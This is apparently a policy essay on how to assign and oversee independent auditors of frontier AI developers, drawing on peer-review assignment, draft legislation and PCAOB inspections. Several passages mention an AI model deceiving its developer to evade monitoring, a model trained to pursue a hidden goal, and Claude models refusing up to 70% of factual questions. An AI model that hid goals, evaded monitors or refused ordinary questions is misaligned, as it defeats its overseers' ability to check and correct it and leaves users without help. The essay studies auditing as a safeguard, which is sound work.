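The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes its members' practice as engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Choosing the time is difficult because results from an early version may not apply to the finished model, which exists only shortly before launch, when there is least time to test it. But the developer judges which times and depths are best, and also sets the launch date.

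Brundage and colleagues write that auditors need a copy of the model without safety guardrails to find out the worst it could do if those guardrails failed. The Frontier Model Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may be helpful, and it wants security guarantees from the auditor first.

Access also changes who is suited to an audit. A team that specialises in reading a model's internal activity might deserve the top fit score if it can see the weights, and a very low one if it can only send the model questions. The assigning body should therefore settle what access auditors will have before it scores them.

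### Records, staff and the right to publish

A developer can withhold records more easily than models because outsiders may not know the records exist. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview the staff involved. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. It also says outsiders who repeat a developer's tests may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, which are often hard to get.

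METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers, and answered a checklist of questions about how OpenAI had trained and tested the model. METR had to take those answers largely on trust. In return for the sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR published it, whereas an author may reply to a review but doesn't get to approve it. METR noted that no other report on its website had required this kind of approval.

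Who picks the records can matter more than how many the auditor reads. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. An auditor that reads 20 chosen at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all the violations and reduce that chance to zero. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs, but only for the highest levels of assurance. Random sampling would also be useful at much lower levels, since it requires hardly anything extra from the developer.

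A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also usually log every question an auditor asks, and could train the next version to do well on them, whereas an author cannot watch a reviewer read. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that hide the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's secrets from the auditor. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

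The commitments with White House deadlines that Stan lists don't include terms of access. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after their deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor that starts on time may therefore spend its first month without a finished standard to check the company against.

### What the Illinois and federal texts guarantee

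The May Senate draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and the July text of the US House's FRONTIER Act both give auditors a right of access. The FRONTIER Act gives more access to an IVO, which judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate, than to the auditor that checks yearly compliance.

| | Illinois draft | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
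|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Timely access to the necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Security rules the developer may impose | Limits on taking notes, copying and removing material; on-site review; confidentiality | The same | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
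| Limits on access | No express duty to report them | No express duty to report them | The report must describe any material limit |
| Public version | Developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The same | The same, but officials can have the redactions reviewed |
| Government's copy | Redacted | Redacted, though another clause calls for an unredacted one | Full report |

The Illinois draft does not mention staff interviews. An auditor could argue that "all materials" covers interviews with the people who wrote them, but a developer's lawyers would probably disagree.

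The rule on note-taking could do a lot of damage to an audit. An auditor that has to read 3,000 pages in a company's office without taking notes will struggle to compare what two documents say about the same decision, and even more to defend a finding six months later. The rules for both compliance audits allow such a restriction if it protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The wording for IVOs is better because it requires restrictions to be "narrowly tailored", which a ban on all notes would rarely be.

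Developers have good reason to redact some things, because a report that explains exactly how a team got past a model's safeguards would help the next person do it. All three regimes require the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it. For IVO reports, the Under Secretary must rule on a disputed redaction within 30 days and may read the full text privately. An easier check would be for the auditor, who has already seen everything, to add a sentence on whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusion.

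Under the July bill, a developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The threshold for a very large developer is revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would hurt a company at that threshold. A company with ten times the revenue would lose about 2% of its daily revenue, and might accept that to keep a launch on schedule.

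Josephine Schwab explains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's RAISE Act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, so a thorough evaluator and a box-ticking consultant satisfy it equally. She wants a rule that no confidentiality agreement can keep findings from the regulator, and an assessment before the largest training runs begin. At that stage there is no finished model to test, so the auditor would depend almost entirely on the developer's plans and staff.

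### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe what an auditor could and could not detect with different amounts of access and time.

| Level | Typical access and time | What the auditor could detect | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks, mostly with one system and the company's documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
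| 2, moderate | Months of gathering direct evidence; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full view of models, computing use and internal decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
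| 4, very high | Continuous; short-notice inspections, hardware checks and several independently selected teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they thought that level three might become possible by early 2027 and level four by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They estimated that either would cost several million dollars a year. Level three also requires that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow developers to pay for their own compliance audits, but an audit funded that way could not reach level three, however much the auditor saw.

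The fit score hardly appears in this scale. A better team would do better work at any level, but it could not examine a system that nobody had told it about. An invented example gives a sense of the proportions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditor would detect this with probability *d*, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the danger is there despite a clean report is

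0.2(1 − *d*) / [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8].

| Team and access | Chance of detecting the danger | Chance it is there after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong team, good access | 90% | 2.4% |
| Average team, good access | 60% | 9.1% |
| Strong team, poor access | 30% | 14.9% |
| Average team, poor access | 20% | 16.7% |

Sending the strong team instead of the average one cuts the remaining risk by almost seven percentage points when access is good, but by less than two when it is poor. The average team with good access leaves less risk than the strong team with poor access. Nobody has measured the true detection rates, and they would differ between kinds of audit. But if access is poor enough, the assigning body could put a lot of effort into matching and gain very little.

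A clean report from a famous team may do harm if readers judge it by the team's reputation. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its assurance level, which would help if readers understood the levels.

### No anonymity and no favours to return

Peer reviewers are anonymous, so they can criticise a powerful researcher without much fear. An auditor has to sign a contract, get an account and interview people, so the developer will know who the auditor is, and probably which of the auditor's employees asked an awkward question.

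After release, an auditor could keep some anonymity by testing the public product through ordinary accounts. The developer would not know which requests were tests, and the auditor could check whether customers were getting the model it had examined earlier. These tests would cover only what customers can reach, and the developer might suspend the accounts for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith research, which could prevent such suspensions.

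Peer reviewers are usually authors too. They know what it is like to get a careless review, and they need other people to review their papers. This encourages some of them to review well and others to trade favours. Developers don't audit their auditors, so they can't trade favours in this way, and a developer that wants leniency has to offer money, jobs or access. But a developer that treats an auditor badly also has no reason to fear the same treatment in return.

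### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to literal peer review by testing each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each ran its in-house tests through the other's API, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published their results on the same day in August.

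Anthropic reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from a joint safety evaluation* (2025) that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them. They refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy without web search. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more things up.

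Rival developers can test each other's models and publish results that make neither side look good. They also have skills and computing power that few auditors can match. An assigning body with too few specialists might be tempted to add the developers' own safety teams to the pool of auditors.

The exercise was much narrower than an audit, though. All six models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. Neither company examined the other's security, records or decisions, and neither seems likely to let a competitor do so. OpenAI warned that differences in access, and each team's familiarity with its own models, ruled out exact comparisons.

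Reciprocity may also have made both sides more polite. When two companies test each other, each knows who would retaliate for a harsh report. Having each developer test the next in a circle would weaken that threat but not remove it, since they could all gain from going easy on each other. Under the conflict rules proposed earlier, a developer could not audit a rival.

Access remained at the developer's discretion throughout. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing. An OpenAI co-founder said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. Even so, Anthropic alone could decide which uses counted as safety testing.

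### What follows a bad report

An author whose paper is rejected loses a few months and submits it to another conference. A developer that chooses its own auditor can similarly hire a different one the next year. Central assignment would remove that option, which would give the developer more reason to contest an unfavorable finding.

An unfavorable audit report could also keep a model from being developed or used. Under the July bill, an IVO's warning of imminent catastrophic risk could lead the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, which Hashim and colleagues describe, an unfavorable report could block a release. A company that expects a finding to block or delay a launch will send lawyers and scientists to contest it, and some of their objections will be right. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have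 structured opportunities to correct factual errors but no say over the conclusions.

Auditors face consequences that reviewers don't. The July bill would protect IVOs from being sued over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Auditors are scarce, and this immunity would keep them from refusing the most dangerous work. But it does not appear to cover a developer's claim that an auditor leaked its secrets, so an auditor would face less legal risk for missing a danger than for revealing too much about one.

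The auditor could still lose its licence, because the Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The only exception is when the IVO had identified the failure and adequate remedies, and the developer ignored those remedies. An IVO that missed a problem because the developer hid it would apparently get no protection, so it should record every document it asked for and did not receive.

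Secrecy also affects the matching. Most papers become public within a few months, but an auditor may have to guard what it learns for years. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material, which could exclude part of an auditor's team or make the auditor ineligible. The Frontier Model Forum wants auditors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. If each developer judges this for itself, it can reject an auditor it dislikes by calling the auditor's security inadequate. The assigning body should test each auditor's security once, against a published standard, and require every developer to accept the result.

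### Making access a condition of assignment

An assigning body could reply that all of this belongs in a standard contract. Every assignment could guarantee six weeks with the version intended for release, a copy without guardrails where the audit needs one, records that the auditor samples itself, and private interviews with staff. The auditor could publish after giving the developer two weeks to correct errors and propose redactions. An independent mediator would settle disputes within days, because a developer launching in three weeks could otherwise get its way by arguing for a month.

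Standard terms of access would help small auditors most, because they have little power to negotiate with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They would also stop developers from giving better access to auditors they like. Reports on different companies would be easier to compare, and the body assigning auditors could score them based on the access they would actually get. The terms would have to vary with the type of audit, since auditors reviewing governance need the board's papers but not the model's weights.

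It is hard to decide what to do when a developer refuses, because withholding an auditor lets the developer escape the audit unless a law requires one. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, told Senate leaders in a September coalition letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The same would be true of a standard contract that nobody had to sign. If a developer needed the audit report to release its model, as it might under the MONITOR Act, it would need the auditor about as much as an author needs reviewers.

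Short of that, the body could publish the refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards. Those standards are somewhat milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, but this is not a finding that the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor could likewise report that it could not reach a conclusion about biological risk, and a regulator could treat that as a reason to delay the release.

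Standard terms also cannot guarantee that the developer has disclosed everything. An auditor cannot demand the records of a training run it does not know about. Technical methods of tracking a company's computing use might eventually reveal hidden runs, but today an employee is more likely to. The contract should therefore let any employee speak to the auditor in private, without asking a manager or telling the company afterwards.

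## Checking whether the assignments produce good audits

Even with good access, some auditors will miss things that others would have found. An assigning body needs to know how much its choice of auditor matters, and whether another way of choosing would produce better audits. Conference organisers have the same questions about their reviewers, and randomised assignment has let them find answers with little extra effort.

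### What conferences learn from random assignments

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, use existing reviews to compare assignment rules. When a conference draws its assignment at random, some reviewers get papers that a different rule would also have given them, and their reviews of those papers are evidence of how that rule would have worked. A conference can also compare two rules by running an experiment, but Saveski and colleagues point out that experiments on peer review take a lot of work, sometimes because they need many extra reviews, and that each one can compare only a few choices.

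The method gives each review a weight, which is the chance of that pairing under the new rule divided by its chance under the rule the conference used. If a pairing had a 50% chance and the new rule would make it certain, the review counts twice. If the new rule would never make the pairing, the review counts for nothing. The estimated average quality under the new rule is

(1/*N*) Σ *Y*ᵢ × *p*′ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, summed over the reviews that people actually wrote,

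where *N* is the number of reviews, *Y*ᵢ is the quality of review *i*, *p*ᵢ is the chance of that pairing under the old rule and *p*′ᵢ is its chance under the new one. Suppose a coin toss sent each of 100 papers to one of two reviewers, and the new rule would always choose the first. She wrote about 50 reviews, each of which now counts twice, so the estimate is roughly the average quality of her reviews.

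Saveski and colleagues applied this to two events that had capped the probability of pairing any reviewer with any paper. One was a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting personal data, with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. The other was a stage of the AAAI 2022 conference that assigned each of 8,450 papers to one of 3,145 senior reviewers, with a cap of 0.52. They measured the quality of the assignments by the expertise and confidence that reviewers reported afterwards.

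The workshop gave equal weight to bids and to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's past work. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 0.75 and 0.9 would have selected reviewers with clearly more expertise. At AAAI, relying mainly on subject areas instead of text would have made the matches worse, but it was unclear whether a text weight above the 0.75 already in use would have improved them. Randomising the assignments reduced their quality very little at either event, and by less than the drop in fit scores had implied, so an assignment with a noticeably lower total score may produce reviews that are almost as good.

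The method cannot directly evaluate a pairing that the old rule could never have made, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The safest response is to calculate the average twice, once with the worst possible score for every missing review and once with the best. If the missing reviews make up a tenth of the new rule's assignments and scores run from 0 to 5, the two averages will differ by half a point, and sampling error will widen the range further. At AAAI, the ranges were too wide to be useful.

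To narrow them, Saveski and colleagues tried two assumptions. The first was that if one pairing scores at least as high as another on text, bids and subject area, it produces a review at least as good. This held for 76% of the AAAI pairs they could compare, so it is only roughly true. The second was that pairings with similar scores produce reviews of similar quality. This helped because most of the missing pairings closely matched a pairing that had produced a review.

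### Why there are too few audits

A pool of five auditors has no such close matches. In the worked example with a cap of 0.5, auditor E had no chance of being assigned to developer W, so even decades of records under that rule would not show how well E would audit W. The closest substitute for E would be a different organisation with different methods. The body also could not use self-rated expertise to measure quality, as Saveski and colleagues did, because auditors have a reason to overstate their expertise.

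The body could run a proper experiment instead, but it would have to wait a long time for the result. Suppose auditors find a certain known flaw in 60% of audits under the old rule, and the body hopes that a new rule will raise this to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of audits it needs under each rule is about

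(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 78.4,

which rounds up to 79, or 158 audits in all. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Six developers with two major releases a year would provide 12 biology audits a year, so the experiment would take about 13 years. The models, the tests and probably most of the auditors would have changed several times by then. If the new rule raised the detection rate only to 70%, the experiment would take almost 60 years.

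Pooling biology, hacking and deception tests would triple the number of audits and cut the 13 years to between four and five, assuming a better rule helps equally in all three areas. The formula also treats every audit as independent. But a few auditors would do all of them, so one excellent team could make whichever rule happened to favour it look good.

A larger difficulty is that somebody has to know which models had the flaw. In Gujarat, a second reading of the same chimney could show that the first was wrong. But there may be no comparable way to check an auditor's report that a model won't deceive its developer.

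### Repeat audits and planted flaws

The body can still learn something by having a second team repeat the work. Where it already assigns two teams to a release test, the second team's report serves as the repeat. Each year it could also pay to repeat a few randomly chosen governance audits that had only one team. It should choose them after the first reports are in, so that teams cannot save their best work for the audits that will be repeated. The developer would also need to keep a copy of the exact model and records that the first team examined.

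Comparing the two teams' separate reports gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose that over a year the first team finds 12 real flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it seems to catch about 60% of flaws. If its 12 are 60% of the total, there were about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

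The estimate depends on the teams working independently. If both run the same benchmark, their findings will overlap heavily and make them look more thorough than they are. Someone also has to decide whether a flaw that only one team reported is real.

Planting flaws avoids that argument because the body knows in advance what there is to find. It could train an openly available model to behave badly in certain situations, or write records for an imaginary company that breaks its own safety policy, and have each auditor look for the problems. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal. The team that failed could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data.

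Planting flaws also provides data much faster than waiting for real ones. Suppose the body plants ten flaws and requires an auditor to find at least eight to pass. An auditor that catches 90% of them on average will pass 93% of the time, and one that catches 60% will pass only 17% of the time. Auditors might do better on planted flaws than on real ones, though, because they know there is something to find. An invented flaw may also be easier to spot than one that emerged by accident in training. I would not plant flaws in a developer's real product, since the developer could tip off an auditor it liked, and somebody might forget to remove one.

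### Waiting for incidents

Real incidents are the most convincing test of an audit but also the slowest. The US House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Comparing auditors on such incidents would require more of them than anyone wants. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident is more useful here because it includes lesser events, such as the theft of model weights or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

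A record without incidents would still be weak evidence that an auditor does good work. If each missed flaw has a one in twenty chance of causing a reportable incident within a year, an auditor that missed ten of them would have about a 60% chance of getting through the year without one. When an incident happens, the body has to check whether the problem was within the audit's scope, whether the auditor had the access to find it, and whether the developer introduced it by changing the model after the audit, before it counts the incident against the auditor.

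### Inspecting the auditors

An overseer can examine how an auditor worked without knowing whether its conclusion was right. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the standards. They model this overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit Congress created in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. They also want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

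The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how the board inspects audit firms. Every year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to review, and which parts of them, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the audit's working papers and interview the people who did it. If they think something is wrong, they tell the firm in writing and consider its reply. Part I.A of the public report lists the most serious failings, which are audits where the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Criticisms of the firm's general quality control stay private if the firm fixes the problem within twelve months.

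The inspectors can see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether thin evidence led to a wrong opinion. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a company restating its accounts. The center represents the audit profession and has an interest in making the failings sound minor, but it is fair to distinguish thin evidence from a wrong opinion. An overseer for AI audits should be able to rerun some of the auditor's tests on the model, so that it can better tell when an opinion is wrong.

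Recent inspections suggest a large improvement in audit quality. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. At the Big Four accounting firms, it fell from 20% to 8%. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for each firm. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

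CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It puts the odds that luck explains the latest fall in EY's rate at 1 in 6,000, so something must have changed, but the rates cannot show whether it was the audits or the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The House had also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The post calls its explanation speculative because firms challenge draft findings in a secret process.

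An overseer's severity can depend on who is in charge. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* calculates that 76% of the fines the PCAOB had imposed in its auditing cases over 23 years came during one chair's tenure of three and a half years. An AI overseer could guard against drift in its inspections by having each year's inspectors re-mark a few old files without knowing the date or the original result. If this year's inspectors pass files that their predecessors failed, a lower failure rate is more likely to reflect lenient inspection than better auditing.

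The rates also do not show how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk, as the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains. Whitehouse (2015) quoted the PCAOB's then chairman asking whether selecting some audits at random would help the board judge how widespread the failings were. With perhaps 78 AI audits a year, an overseer could inspect ten at random and another ten that it had concerns about, and publish the two failure rates separately.

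The PCAOB is still operating, and in November 2026 it approved a plan to overhaul its inspections and a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Its chair wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This might let inspectors cover more audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

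Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could convene expert panels on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking IVOs' licences. An IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if it departed from its approved plan badly enough to impair its work. An inspector could check for both without waiting for a model to cause harm. But inspectors would have to understand the methods as well as the auditors do, and the field has only a few hundred specialists, so hiring inspectors would leave fewer people to do audits.

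### Warning signs in the assignment records

The assigning body can find some problems much sooner in its own records. It could count most of the signs in the table below every quarter with almost no effort.

Differences in auditors' findings need more care, because an auditor may report more problems only because it was assigned worse developers. Random assignment makes that less likely. Suppose two auditors with the same chances of getting each developer do eight similar audits each, and one reports a serious problem in six while the other reports one. A gap that large, in either direction, would arise by luck only about 4% of the time. But five auditors make ten pairs to compare, so the body will sometimes see such a gap when nothing is wrong, and it should order a repeat audit before accusing anyone.

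| Sign | What may be going wrong |
|---|---|
| The body grants more conflict waivers | The pool is too small, or exceptions have become routine |
| More audits have only the minimum number of eligible auditors | One illness or new conflict could leave an audit without a team, and the draw is predictable |
| One auditor does a growing share of all the work | Its mistakes affect most developers, and the body cannot afford to drop it |
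| Auditors refuse more assignments | Fees are too low, deadlines are too short or access is poor |
| Developers object more often, especially to the same auditor | The auditor is careless, or it is strict and developers want to be rid of it |
| Findings vary more by auditor than by developer | Auditors are using different standards, or some are missing problems or being lenient |
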